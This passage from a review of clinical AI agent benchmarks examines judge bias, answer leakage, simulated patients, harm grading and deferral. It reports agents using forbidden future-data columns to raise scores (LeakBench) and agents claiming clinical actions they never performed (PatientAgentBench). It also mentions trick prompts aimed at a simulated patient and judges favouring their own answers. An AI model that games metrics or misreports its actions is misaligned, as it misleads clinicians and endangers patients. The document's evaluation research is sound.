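Judges can also be too strict. In *PatientAgentBench*, they scored safety almost a full point lower than clinicians did. Developers therefore can't apply a standard correction and have to check their judge against physicians on each task. Replacing general principles with detailed criteria can bring judges closer to experts. In *RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates personal health agents, this change raised agreement between the two from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79.

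Models acting as judges also favor their own answers. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and rank all eight answers to each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was nearly three places. The judges weren't told which model had written each answer, so hiding the names doesn't solve the problem. A benchmark that uses one of the tested models as its judge may give that model an unfair advantage.

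### Do judges prefer long answers?

Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight. This doesn't prove that the judges were biased toward longer answers, because completeness was one of the grading criteria and a longer answer may be more complete. The researchers had not finished the physician review that could help settle this.

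*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) suggests that detailed criteria reduce the problem. Longer answers to the same question still scored higher. But a model whose answers averaged about 230 characters had almost the same mean score (0.875) as one whose answers averaged about 520 (0.868). The judges seemed to give higher scores to answers that covered more of the criteria, whatever their length. An agent could still exploit such a judge by listing as many tests and treatments as possible, unless the criteria penalize unnecessary ones.

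Some benchmarks therefore favor shorter answers in their scoring. HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions, deducts 0.0000294 points for each character beyond 2,000, according to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system tested on this benchmark. The system's developers cut its average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789, which would reduce the deduction from 0.07 to 0.02. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) raises the scores of short answers. These adjustments discourage padding, but they can also penalize an answer for including a warning that the patient needed.

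### What do guidelines leave out?

A guideline gives graders a definite standard that doesn't depend on any one hospital's habits. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, two oncologists agreed with 93% of the benchmark's verdicts, and with each other on 22 of the 25 answers they both reviewed.

But guidelines describe typical patients. Bao and colleagues' agent chose surgery for all 147 patients it had correctly diagnosed with appendicitis, and for 100 of the 101 with an inflamed gallbladder. The hospital's records show these operations in 92.5% of appendicitis cases and 90.0% of gallbladder cases. Some of the remaining patients may have been too ill for surgery, refused it or arranged to have it later. One of the study's measures is the share of recommended treatments that an agent orders, so an agent can score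 well by choosing surgery for everyone, and it loses no points for missing an exception.

Guidelines also change, so a doctor's decision that was standard when the patient came in can violate current ones. Guidelines cover only some decisions, too. Bao and colleagues could use their guideline-based drug evaluation for only seven diseases, and only when the agent's diagnosis was correct. An agent's adherence score therefore excludes the patients it misdiagnosed, whose treatment is most likely to be wrong.

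### Which reference answer suits which claim?

The right choice depends on what the developers want to claim about the agent:

| Claim about the agent | Suitable reference answer | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| It can draft billing codes | ICD codes from the stay | The agreement rate between professional coders, for comparison |
| It can recognize a patient's diseases | Diagnoses that physicians confirm from the chart | ICD codes can substitute only where studies have shown them to be accurate and complete |
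| It can predict what a hospital's doctors will order | Recorded orders | Cases from the hospital that will use it |
| It knows the standard treatment for a common disease | Published guidelines | Penalties for unnecessary treatment, and patients who are exceptions |
| It gives sound advice for a particular patient | Criteria written by several physicians | Graders checked against physicians on each type of criterion, and no model judging its own answers |

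## Does the record give away the answer?

A sound reference answer is of little use if the agent can find it in the material it receives. Every benchmark built from hospital records uses patients whose doctors have already made the diagnosis, and the agent may see some of what those doctors learned later. An obvious example is the AgentEHR run in which the agent read the discharge summary for the stay it was asked about. Most leakage is harder to notice because the text doesn't name the disease.

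### How later knowledge gets in

The patient's history is one common way for the answer to leak into the record. MIMIC has no note written by an emergency doctor on the patient's arrival, so developers take the history from the discharge summary, whose author knew how the case turned out. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, November 2026) gives an invented example. A triage nurse, who decides how urgently each patient needs care, records that a 68-year-old woman is weak, with a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The summary later describes two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for knee pain. Both details point to bleeding in the digestive tract, though the summary never mentions it. The woman may have reported them on arrival, or the summary's author may have selected them because bleeding turned out to be the cause.

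Codes and times added afterwards can also mislead. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that MIMIC doesn't mark which diagnoses were present on admission. A code for pneumonia could therefore describe the reason for the stay or an infection the patient caught on the ward a week later. AgentEHR uses invented times for diagnoses because of the same gap, and these times put the question at the end of the stay.

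Developers can also leak the outcome through their choice of patients. Ferber and colleagues selected MIRA's patients by their final diagnosis and required a matching diagnosis from the emergency department. They wanted to exclude diseases that appeared or became clear only later in the stay, since MIRA could see results from only the first 24 hours. But the rule also excludes patients whom the emergency doctors misdiagnosed. Someone admitted with suspected gastritis who turned out to have pancreatitis would not be in the benchmark. A high score therefore can't show that an agent would catch diagnoses that emergency doctors miss.

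Finally, a simulator that returns only the tests the hospital did can reveal what the treating team suspected. In Ferber and colleagues' example, MIRA requested a long list of blood values for a patient with pneumonia. Most had results, but D-dimer, which helps doctors rule out blood clots, came back as "N/A". An agent could infer that the team wasn't seriously considering a clot in the lungs. A test that was done can reveal even more. The average patient had only about one microbiology test, so if the record contains a urine culture, somebody probably suspected a urinary tract infection, whatever the culture showed.

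Zhu and colleagues didn't separately measure how much the list of tests gives away the diagnosis. Researchers could do so by training a program to guess the diagnosis from that list, with the results removed.

### How much does the history help?

Zhu and colleagues' audit is the most detailed attempt to measure hindsight in these benchmarks. They collected 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, one per patient, in the 50 most common diagnosis categories (excluding injuries and mental disorders). For 1,053 of these patients, they compared four descriptions:

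- the patient's sex and main complaint
- a reconstruction of what staff knew on arrival, which adds vital signs and other triage data, allergies, past illnesses and family history
- a summary like those in DiagGym, a training environment for diagnostic agents, where a language model writes up the patient's state before arrival and a filter rejects any summary that names the diagnosis
- the history from the discharge summary

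Four open models (three versions of Qwen2.5 and Microsoft's Phi-4) read one description at a time and chose among the 50 categories. In a separate experiment, six agents could also order up to eight examinations and receive the real results. The table shows the average share of correct diagnoses.

| Description | Text only | Text only, diagnosis terms deleted | Text only, 1,091 other patients | Agents that could order tests |
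|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% | 23.5% | Not tested |
| Reconstruction of arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% | 25.0% | 30.7% |
| Model-written summary | 39.7% | 36.1% | 36.2% | 37.9% |
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% | 43.1% | 43.2% |

The models scored about 14 points higher with the summary than with the reconstruction, and about 20 points higher with the discharge history. Writing style explains little of this, since accuracy rose by only 1.5 points when a model rewrote the reconstruction as a narrative.

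Removing the names of diseases didn't close the gaps either. When the researchers ran DiagGym's filter, it rejected 35% of the summaries, but 47% of those that passed still contained a diagnosis term. Deleting these terms from every description lowered all the scores by a few points and left the gaps as large as before. Many of the remaining clues are symptoms, such as "melena" (black stools). The summary helped most with diseases that doctors usually confirm with a scan or procedure. It raised accuracy by 48 points for intestinal obstruction and 34 points for strokes caused by a blocked artery, but not at all for headache.

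The last column also suggests that discharge-based text leaves an agent less to investigate. Four of the six agents used the same models as the text-only experiment. With test ordering, their average rose from 25.4% to 30.8% when they were given the reconstruction, but fell from 39.7% to 38.3% when they were given the summary. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different instructions. If the pattern holds, a benchmark that supplies such summaries is a poor test of how well an agent seeks information.

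When the summary replaced the reconstruction, only Phi-4 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model swapped places in the agents' ranking. Hindsight may therefore distort estimates of an agent's accuracy more than comparisons between agents. However, these agents varied widely in size and ability, and nobody has tested whether the ranking of closely matched models would hold.

### Is the whole gap hindsight?

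The record probably gives away less of the answer than the 14 and 20 points suggest. Those figures combine hindsight with ordinary history-taking, so Zhu and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, and the true effect could be much smaller. A doctor who asks the bleeding woman about her stools learns about them without hindsight, but the triage record contains only a nurse's brief notes. Measuring the effect of hindsight would require notes that doctors wrote when patients arrived, before they knew the diagnosis. Stanford's records contain many more notes than MIMIC, so a team there might be able to do this.

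The researchers originally set out to show that simulated test results leak the diagnosis, and wrote down a pass criterion before each test. None of the tests met its criterion. They found the gap only afterwards, while exploring the case text, and then registered a repeat on 1,091 other patients from the same collection. The repeat succeeded, with gaps of 11 and 18 points, so the finding is unlikely to be due to chance.

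The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. When the instructions were reworded, one model's gain from the discharge history fell from 21 points to 7, although it still gained 10 points from the summary. The researchers tested only open models that they could run on their own server. A stronger model might narrow the gap by extracting more from a sparse triage record, or widen it by spotting more clues in the summary.

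### Do simulated test results leak the diagnosis?

Some developers avoid returning "N/A" for tests the hospital never did by having a language model make up plausible results. The model usually has the patient's full record, including the final diagnosis, so its results could point to the answer. SDBench, the set of written cases on which Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, works this way.

Zhu and colleagues examined six simulators. Two were "world models", which had learned from real records how test results tend to look. One was DiagGym's own, and the other was a smaller model that the researchers trained. The remaining four were "gatekeepers", general models instructed to write a result that fits the case.

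To measure leakage, the researchers trained a program to recognize the diagnosis from real laboratory results. They then ran it on simulated results for 460 patients and calculated how much of the real diagnostic signal survived:

retention = (*p*(simulated) − 0.02) / (*p*(real) − 0.02)

Here *p* is the average probability that the program assigns to the correct category, and 0.02 is the probability it would assign by guessing among 50 categories. If *p* were 0.12 with real results and 0.045 with simulated ones, retention would be 0.025 / 0.10, or 25%.

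Giving a simulator the diagnosis improved the program's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The simulated results were also less informative than the real ones. When simulators worked from the case description alone, the gatekeepers retained 16% to 32% of the signal in the real results, and DiagGym's world model retained 72%. A more flexible program recovered 43% to 62% from the gatekeepers, so the exact figures depend on which program is used to measure the signal.

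A simulator can still help an agent by making a patient look more typical than they were. Most people with a urinary tract infection have white blood cells in their urine, for example, but one patient's sample might be normal. A simulator changed 61% of such unexpectedly normal results to abnormal when it had the full file, and 39% when it had only the patient's sex and complaint.

Simulated test results may have raised one agent's score. Among 175 patients with conditions that laboratory tests usually settle, the agent's top five diagnoses included the right one 8 percentage points more often with simulated results than with real ones. For its first choice, the difference was under 2 points. The researchers picked these conditions after the main tests, so the finding is tentative and needs further study.

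The audit doesn't show that simulators in general avoid leaking the diagnosis. It covered only laboratory results, and a model given the diagnosis of appendicitis has more room to hint at it in a written scan report. The agents in the registered test also made little use of the laboratory, so they could have gained little from leaks in its results. They were correct 20.7% of the time with real results and 19.6% with none. SDBench's own simulator, OpenAI's o4-mini, was not in the audit because the researchers kept all patient data on their server.

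### Changing the simulated patient

*PULSE-CARE* (Dutta, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of benchmarks in which a model plays the patient. According to Zhu and colleagues, it showed that agents' scores change substantially when a different model plays the patient. A score therefore applies only to the patient model used in the test.

Two benchmarks from September 2026 were less sensitive to the choice of simulated patient. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy on 100 cases stayed within 2 points whichever of three models played the patient. The model playing the patient had to answer from the doctor's note, deny any symptom the note didn't mention, and say "don't know" to anything else it couldn't answer. These strict rules left the model little freedom, which may explain the stable scores. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), changing the simulated patient changed the scores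 but broadly preserved the ranking. That comparison used 50 tasks and needed new conversations for each simulated patient, so some of the change in scores may be due to chance.

Stable scores across three simulators don't rule out hindsight, because simulators working from the same discharge summary can all reveal the same clues. Checks of a simulated patient's faithfulness can miss hindsight too. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians checked whether each statement in 32 conversations matched the record and sounded like a real patient. A simulated patient who mentioned black stools would pass both checks, even if the detail was in the record only because a doctor already knew about the bleeding.

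### What did MIRA's disclosure check cover?

Ferber and colleagues checked for a narrower problem, leaks in which the simulated patient reveals the diagnosis or another medical conclusion from the notes that a patient would not have known on arrival. The physician who reviewed all 933 encounters found none, so the true rate is probably below 0.4%. The researchers also made 880 attempts to trick the patient into a leak, for instance by posing as a supervisor or asking for a reply as a poem, and none succeeded.

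In 31 encounters, the patient mentioned earlier tests or another doctor's suspicion. The researchers recorded these mentions separately because real patients often know such things. They were most common with pancreatic cancer, occurring in 22% of those encounters.

The check covers one route well and leaves the others to different parts of the design:

| Route | Covered by the check? | Other precautions |
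|---|---|---|
| The patient states the diagnosis | Yes | The patient's instructions say to ignore later findings |
| Hindsight shaped the history | No | MIRA starts with only the main complaint and has to ask for the rest |
| Codes and times added later | No | MIRA receives only the earliest result of each test from the first 24 hours |
| Selection by final diagnosis | No | MIRA doesn't receive the list of eight diseases |
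| Results only for recorded tests | No | The physicians had the same restriction |
| MIMIC in the training data | No | The researchers warn that the scores may be too high |

Ferber and colleagues argue that an unusually coherent patient would help MIRA and the physicians equally, since they all questioned the same one. That reasonably defends the comparison with physicians, but it doesn't support using MIRA's 88.9% accuracy to estimate how it would do with real patients. Subtracting the gap that Zhu and colleagues found wouldn't correct the estimate, because their models were weaker and chose among 50 categories.

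### Agents that build prediction models

In the benchmarks discussed so far, leakage is usually something the developers failed to remove, but LeakBench, from October 2026, tests whether an agent will introduce it. The agent's task is to build a statistical model, not to diagnose patients. It receives a table of past admissions and has to decide which columns the model may use to predict which patients will die in the hospital.

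Some columns contain information from after the moment of prediction. A patient's length of stay, for example, is unknown until the stay ends. LeakBench has three datasets: one synthetic, one of 430,731 adult admissions from MIMIC-IV, and one of 1.94 million admissions to 14 Chinese hospitals. The MIMIC model must predict 24 hours after admission, so it may use early laboratory results but not the last ones of the stay.

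In September 2026, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each used forbidden columns in 10 of 10 runs when their only goal was a high score. When the instructions told them to use only what was available at admission, neither used them in any of 10 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the forbidden columns in both conditions, but that result comes from a single chat test. Two earlier models broke the explicit rule in August, DeepSeek-chat in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4o in 4 of 10, although the researchers have no full logs of those runs.

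A simple program that keeps adding whichever column most improves the score also chose the forbidden ones, so the problem can occur without any intent to cheat. On the synthetic data, one model scored 0.45 with these columns and 0.27 without them, on a 0-to-1 scale of how well it identifies the few patients who die. In a hospital, the model could achieve only the lower score, because the forbidden information would not exist yet.

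Bao and colleagues describe LeakBench as a testbed rather than a validated benchmark because no independent experts have checked its rules. Its results are most relevant to prediction tasks like HealthAgentBench's. The results also suggest that developers of diagnosis benchmarks shouldn't leave later information in a database and trust the agent not to use it.

### Could the models have seen the records in training?

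A model that had memorized a patient's discharge summary could name the diagnosis without investigating. Ferber and colleagues consider it unlikely that GPT-4o was trained on MIMIC, because researchers must register for access. But they can't rule it out, because developers don't publish their training data, and they suggest treating MIRA's results as a possible upper bound.

Requiring registration does little to keep such a widely used dataset out of models' training data. Many research groups hold copies, papers include excerpts from cases, and a sample of MIMIC-IV is public. A model could also learn the Boston hospital's usual practices from this material without memorizing any one patient.

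Researchers can test for memorization by giving a model the start of a note and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. An exact match would be strong evidence that the model had seen the note, but a failure would prove little, since a model can retain the diagnosis without the wording. MIMIC's privacy terms also limit which outside services can receive the text.

Another way to check for memorization is to compare a model's results on cases from its training data with its results on cases its developers held back. Zhu and colleagues did a rough version of this with DiagGym's simulator. The simulator retained 70% of the diagnostic signal on 225 held-back cases and 72% on the audit's own cases, some of which may have been in its training data. The similar results give no sign of memorization, but the two sets contained different patients, and the margins of error were about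 15 points either way. The test also covered only a simulator, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o or any other model that runs an agent was trained on MIMIC.

Private records from another hospital would be safer, but fewer outsiders could check the results. The protection would also weaken once the developers published the cases, as Liu and colleagues did with PhysicianBench.

### What do the defenses leave open?

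Cutting off the record at the time of the decision removes later information, as long as the timestamps are right. It doesn't help when developers have taken a history from the discharge summary and placed it at the time of admission. It can also leave the agent with less information than the doctors had, since MIMIC doesn't keep interim culture results.

Deleting columns that give away the answer works when developers know what each column contains. But an agent or a developer can combine forbidden values into a new column with a harmless name, such as "risk score". In LeakBench, a filter that looked for suspicious names failed. The leaks were caught by a program that traced every column back to its source and rejected any column whose source was missing.

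Replacing the name of the disease with a placeholder can make the diagnosis easier to predict. Ferber and colleagues used underscores, a common practice. When Zhu and colleagues tried a placeholder of this kind, a simple text classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because the number and position of the blanks were clues. Deleting the words avoided this. The choice between placeholders and deletion hardly affected language models, but neither method removes telltale symptoms.

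Auditing a simulator can show whether it adds hints, but not whether the case itself contains them. Reviewing the agent's steps can also catch correct answers reached through forbidden shortcuts. For CliniCARE-Bench, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases. Up to 20% of a system's correct verdicts depended on steps that the case writers had ruled out. This kind of review requires someone to list the forbidden shortcuts in advance.

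To avoid selecting patients by final diagnosis, developers could include everyone who arrives with a given complaint, such as abdominal pain. They would then need a reliable reference answer for patients whose pain went away without explanation.

Zhu and colleagues recommend building cases from information recorded on arrival, or at least reporting a score based on that information alongside the main one. This score may be too low because a triage record leaves out much of what a doctor would learn by asking, while a score based on the discharge summary may be too high. An agent that could question the real patient would probably score somewhere between the two.

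## Do the scores show how dangerous the mistakes are?

Suppose two agents each treat 100 patients. The first makes ten mistakes, all harmless omissions, such as not booking a routine cholesterol test. The second makes five mistakes, each of which could kill someone, such as giving potassium to a patient who already has too much. The first agent's accuracy is 90% and the second's is 95%, so the second would rank higher on almost every benchmark described so far.

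Liu and colleagues describe an adrenal case in PhysicianBench in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed one checkpoint for omitting a referral and another for a plan that included a potentially harmful drug. Either failure alone would have made the agent fail the whole task, so the task score would be the same for both.

### Grading mistakes by severity

For *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), raters estimated how badly acting on a model's medical answer could hurt someone, on a scale from no harm to death. They judged 29.7% of the answers from one model, Flan-PaLM, to be potentially harmful. The paper warns that such ratings are subjective, since physicians often differ about severity even when they know the circumstances.

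*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark around such ratings. Its 100 cases, like PhysicianBench's, come from Stanford's electronic consultations. The model receives the case as text and replies with a plan, so NOHARM doesn't test whether an agent can search a record or place an order.

To prepare the grading, eight language models proposed 17,278 good and bad actions for the 100 cases, and the researchers merged them into 4,249. Three board-certified physicians then rated every action from 1 to 9:

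| Rating | What the physician thinks | What counts as a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The patient should get this | Omitting it, with severe (9), moderate (8) or mild (7) harm |
| 6, 5 or 4 | The benefit is uncertain | Neither choice |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The patient should not get this | Recommending it, with mild (3), moderate (2) or severe (1) harm |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise it drops one level.

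The researchers report that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. But ratings of 7, 8 and 9 from three physicians count as agreement, even though the physicians agree only that the action is appropriate, not on how much harm omitting it would do. On 84% of actions, the three ratings were identical or one physician differed by a single point, but even a single point can separate moderate harm from severe harm.

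The mid-2026 version of the study weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. With these weights, the first agent's ten omissions total at most 10 and the second agent's five errors total 120, which reverses their ranking.

The main score is an F1 that uses the same weights. Suppose physicians named three correct actions for the 71-year-old woman with a potassium level of 6.2: doing an electrocardiogram to check her heart (weight 24), stopping the two drugs that raise potassium (8) and giving advice about diet (1). They also marked giving a potassium supplement as severely harmful (24).

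| Agent's plan | Right actions found | Weighted recall | Weighted precision | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the diet advice | 2 of 3 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Everything except the electrocardiogram | 2 of 3 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| All three, plus a potassium supplement | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The weights give the first two plans different scores, while an ordinary count would score them the same. But the third plan could kill her and still scores well above the second, because its right actions offset the dangerous one. A weighted average can therefore still hide harm. The study also reports the share of cases with at least one severe error, which would count the second and third plans equally.

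Wu and colleagues chose the weights because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of the models. This stability makes the ranking more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones.

### How often do models make severe errors?

In the first version of NOHARM, from December 2025, the share of cases with at least one severe error ranged from about 9% for the best of 31 models to 22.2% for the worst. In the mid-2026 version, which includes newer models and medical search tools, it ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%.

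Both versions include an imaginary model that never recommends any treatment or test. It was scored as causing severe harm in about 29% of cases in the first version and 37% in the second. Its behavior was the same in both, so the scoring must have changed, and the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. All these figures describe harm that could follow if a doctor carried out the plan exactly as written, and nobody measured what happened to patients.

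Omissions, such as not recommending a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors in the first version and over 80% in the second. This is partly because the cases offer more chances to leave out something vital than to do something very harmful. Even if a program picked actions at random, 63.9% of its severe errors would be omissions. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. Many of the missing items were counseling or follow-up, which a doctor reading the plan might add anyway.

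Omissions still matter because a doctor reviewing a plan can see a wrong drug in it, but will notice a missing test only by thinking of that test independently. They were also the most common reasoning failure of the two leading models on PhysicianBench in May 2026.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks are a weak guide to these results. In the first version, the models' safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Each correlation accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety scores. Scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, had no statistically significant correlation with safety. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 31 models.

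Some studies score harmful acts and harmful omissions separately. *IatroBench* (2026) grades omissions on their own scale, from 0 to 4 (worst). In one of its scenarios about reducing the harm from a risky activity, GPT-5.2 scored 4, while four of the other five models scored 1. A model that withholds advice to avoid doing harm can look safe if the benchmark counts only harmful acts.

### Agents that place orders

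A harmful order can reach a patient faster than harmful advice, but benchmarks for agents that place orders seldom grade harm. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tried to add such grades to MedAgentBench. The study takes correct runs and inserts one error into each, such as a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Rules then assign each of the 416 faulty runs to one of four levels of potential harm:

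- **S0:** a lapse in procedure that would plausibly not affect the patient
- **S1:** no harm, or only a need for monitoring
- **S2:** temporary harm that needs treatment
- **S3:** permanent harm, a need for life support, or death

A dose ten times too high has a severity rating of S3, while one ten times too low is rated S2. Not replacing magnesium is rated S3 if the patient's magnesium level is below 1.0 mg per deciliter. No clinician has reviewed these severity ratings, and only 12 of the 416 errors are rated S3.

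Dangerous errors are scarce partly because MedAgentBench gives agents few chances to make them. Only three of its 300 tasks require the agent to order a drug, so Ghafouri wrote 15 more. A score of 94% on the original tasks is therefore almost no evidence of whether an agent prescribes safely.

The benchmark's own grader also passed all 38 runs in which the agent placed an order without the required laboratory check. The orders in these runs were correct, so they would not have harmed the patient. But an agent that skips the check will eventually give potassium to someone who doesn't need it.

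The grader also accepted flawed runs when no errors had been inserted. It accepted 587 runs from two open models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B. In nine of them, the agent was right to place no order but had never looked up the result that would justify this. Rule-based checks can catch such lapses. LLM judges are less dependable, and one of the six tested, MedGemma 27B, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses.

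Agents that talk to patients directly can harm them by claiming to have done things they haven't. In *PatientAgentBench*, some agents invented details of a pharmacy or reported clinical actions without making the tool calls to carry them out. These errors could lead a patient to wait for help that isn't coming. The share of cases that passed the safety criteria ranged from 56% to 99% across agents, and only the triage scores varied more.

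### What does zero in 56 show?

Severe errors may be too rare for a benchmark to measure. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compares ward-round records that DeepSeek, ChatGPT and physicians wrote for poisoned patients. Average harm was low in all three groups, but 8 of DeepSeek's 256 records were rated highly harmful, compared with 5 of ChatGPT's and 2 of the physicians'. Some of these records assigned critically ill patients to a lower level of nursing care. The paper reports a P value of 0.02 for the difference, but a standard chi-squared test on these counts gives about 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

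The medication-safety review of MIRA has the same difficulty. A board-certified physician examined the agent's orders for 56 patients and found no high-severity drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsuitable for the patient's kidney function. The physician also found no unsafe opioid orders or dangerous combinations of drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm. In three cases the agent ordered overlapping treatments, which the physician considered reasonable but poorly explained.

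This is a good result, but an agent with a serious problem could get it by luck. If an agent wrote dangerous orders for one patient in 100, a review of 56 patients would find no dangerous orders 57% of the time (0.99^56 = 0.57).

To find the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible after *n* patients without an error, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

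(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 56 patients, *p* is about 5%, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about one patient in 20. Ferber and colleagues, who found no leaks in 933 conversations, used a slightly more cautious method that would give a limit of 6.4% here.

The limit is even higher for errors that are possible only in some patients, such as ordering a drug that conflicts with an allergy. If only ten of the 56 patients had poor kidney function, finding no kidney-dosing errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26% among such patients. The physician could also rate a case "likely safe" when nothing in the record contradicted the order, so gaps in the record made that rating more likely.

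The 56 patients had 468 prescriptions, but these can't substitute for 468 patients. Many were for drugs the patients already took at home, and whether two drugs interact depends on the patient's whole list. The physician also checked each prescription's details and found 11 wrong doses, 8 wrong units and 15 wrong routes, such as an injection instead of a tablet. The physician recorded only whether each detail was right, not how much harm a mistake could do.

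To rule out a harm rate as high as one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 cases with no harmful events. If one event occurred, they would need about 4,700. To show that one agent causes harm in one case per 1,000 and another in two, they would need roughly 23,500 cases for each agent. The table shows which harm rates researchers could rule out with current benchmarks if no harmful events occurred.

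| Benchmark or review | Cases | Highest plausible rate after no events | How it grades harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA's medication review | 56 | 5.2% | One physician |
| NOHARM | 100 | 3.0% | Three physicians per action |
| PhysicianBench | 100 | 3.0% | Some checkpoints reject unsafe advice |
| MedAgentBench | 300 | 1.0% | Not graded |
| MIRA's main benchmark | 574 | 0.5% | Not graded |
| ClinEnv | 3,509 | 0.09% | Not graded |
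| AgentEHR | About 9,800 | 0.03% | Not graded |

Only the last two have more than 3,000 cases. Software compares their answers with the hospital's records, which makes that size possible but can't detect harm. For instance, Lu and colleagues could count how often an agent's drug differs from the hospital's, but not how often the difference would injure someone. Also, only one of the six tasks in AgentEHR's total concerns prescriptions.

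In the test of admission decisions, MIRA missed none of the 38 cases in which the patient needed a hospital bed, but a true miss rate of up to 7.6% is still plausible. The test's 80 cases were also variations on only 20 real patients, so they contain less information than cases from 80 separate patients would.

A more practical approach is for developers to collect several hundred cases involving kidney failure, drug allergies or risky combinations of drugs, where a careless agent is likely to make a dangerous mistake. Testing agents on these cases would reveal a weakness with far fewer patients than an ordinary sample would need, though it wouldn't measure the error rate in an ordinary clinic.

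### Do irrelevant details change the answer?

An agent that treats a patient correctly when they are calm should also do so when they are anxious. PhysicianBench measures success across repeated attempts, but this doesn't test that kind of consistency because every attempt uses the same case.

Ferber and colleagues ran a better check by testing MIRA on altered patients, such as anxious ones or ones who spoke only German. They called its performance stable, but the ranges of uncertainty are wide. With anxious patients, the true effect on accuracy could be from a fall of 7.5 points to a rise of 5. When the patient's sex was different, accuracy fell by 10 points, with an uncertainty range of 2.5 to 17.5. A claim of stability would require showing that any fall is small, and these results don't show that.

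A patient's sex can also be relevant to the diagnosis. Pain in the lower right abdomen suggests appendicitis in anyone, but in a woman it can also come from an ovary. Some of the 10-point fall could therefore reflect a reasonable change in the agent's reasoning. The anxiety and language variations are better tests because they are less likely to change the correct diagnosis.

NOHARM deals with this by having specialists choose the changes. For each case, they reviewed 20 possible alterations, such as an extra item in the medical history, and picked ten that should not affect the advice. This produced 1,000 altered cases. The study reports each system's worst score as the number of versions of a case increases, and scores fell less for medical search tools than for general models. Some of the decline comes automatically from taking the worst of more scores, just as AgentEHR's best-of-many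 scores rise automatically, so the comparison between systems is more informative than the decline itself.

*EHR-RobustGym* (2026) tests how stable an agent's performance is by pairing 5,486 clean questions about MIMIC-IV with versions that contain noise in the records, the values or the wording of the question. The agent searches the database with code, which is closer to an agent's real work than reading a rewritten case description. However, the agent answers questions about the data, some of them about groups of patients, and does not make treatment decisions.

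### Does the agent defer when it should?

When a patient's record doesn't have enough information to answer a question, a doctor can order another test, call a specialist or wait. Most benchmarks give an agent no reason to do any of these. If a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, guessing can only raise the agent's score.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, deferring earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *w* points. An agent that is right with probability *p* should answer only if:

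*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

With a penalty of 4 points for a wrong answer, the agent should defer unless it is at least 80% sure. The penalty should be much higher for a decision that could kill the patient.

Chatrath and colleagues compared 22 earlier medical benchmarks and found that none fully scored this ability. Three scored it partly, including EHRSQL, which contains unanswerable questions. MedAgentBench, PhysicianBench, ClinEnv and MIRA's benchmark did not score it. MIRA, for example, can finish a case only by giving a diagnosis and admitting the patient.

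In CliniCARE-Bench, an agent audits a patient's record and answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The usual test is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. If the hospital measured creatinine only once in that time and the level hadn't risen, the right answer is "lack of data", because a later rise could have gone unrecorded. If the patient was already on dialysis, the right answer is "medically ambiguous", because creatinine no longer reflects how well the kidneys work.

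The best of 16 systems gave the right verdict in 76.1% of cases. For all 16, giving a definite answer when they should have deferred was a more common error than deferring when they should have answered. The reference verdicts come mainly from three language models, which all agreed on 556 of the 750 cases. These models had detailed rules for each verdict, and clinicians reviewed a sample, but the reference verdicts may be least certain in the cases that call for deferral.

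*GPAgentBench-2K* tests the same ability in primary care, where the agent can treat a patient or refer them to a specialist. Of the 485 test patients, 201 needed a referral. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy of 16 models, 70.0%, but it did not refer 67.2% of those 201 patients. Kimi K2.6 missed fewer of them, 40.3%, but its diagnostic accuracy was only 56.7%, and it referred 71.8% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have treated, about 200 people.

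Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred only 13.4% of the patients who didn't need a referral, but it failed to refer 77.1% of those who did. These rates imply that it chose correctly between treatment and referral for about 60% of patients, while an agent that never referred anyone would have been right for 59%.

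## Do benchmark results predict what happens in clinics?

A hospital that is thinking of using an agent wants to know whether its patients will be better off. A benchmark score can answer that only if four assumptions hold:

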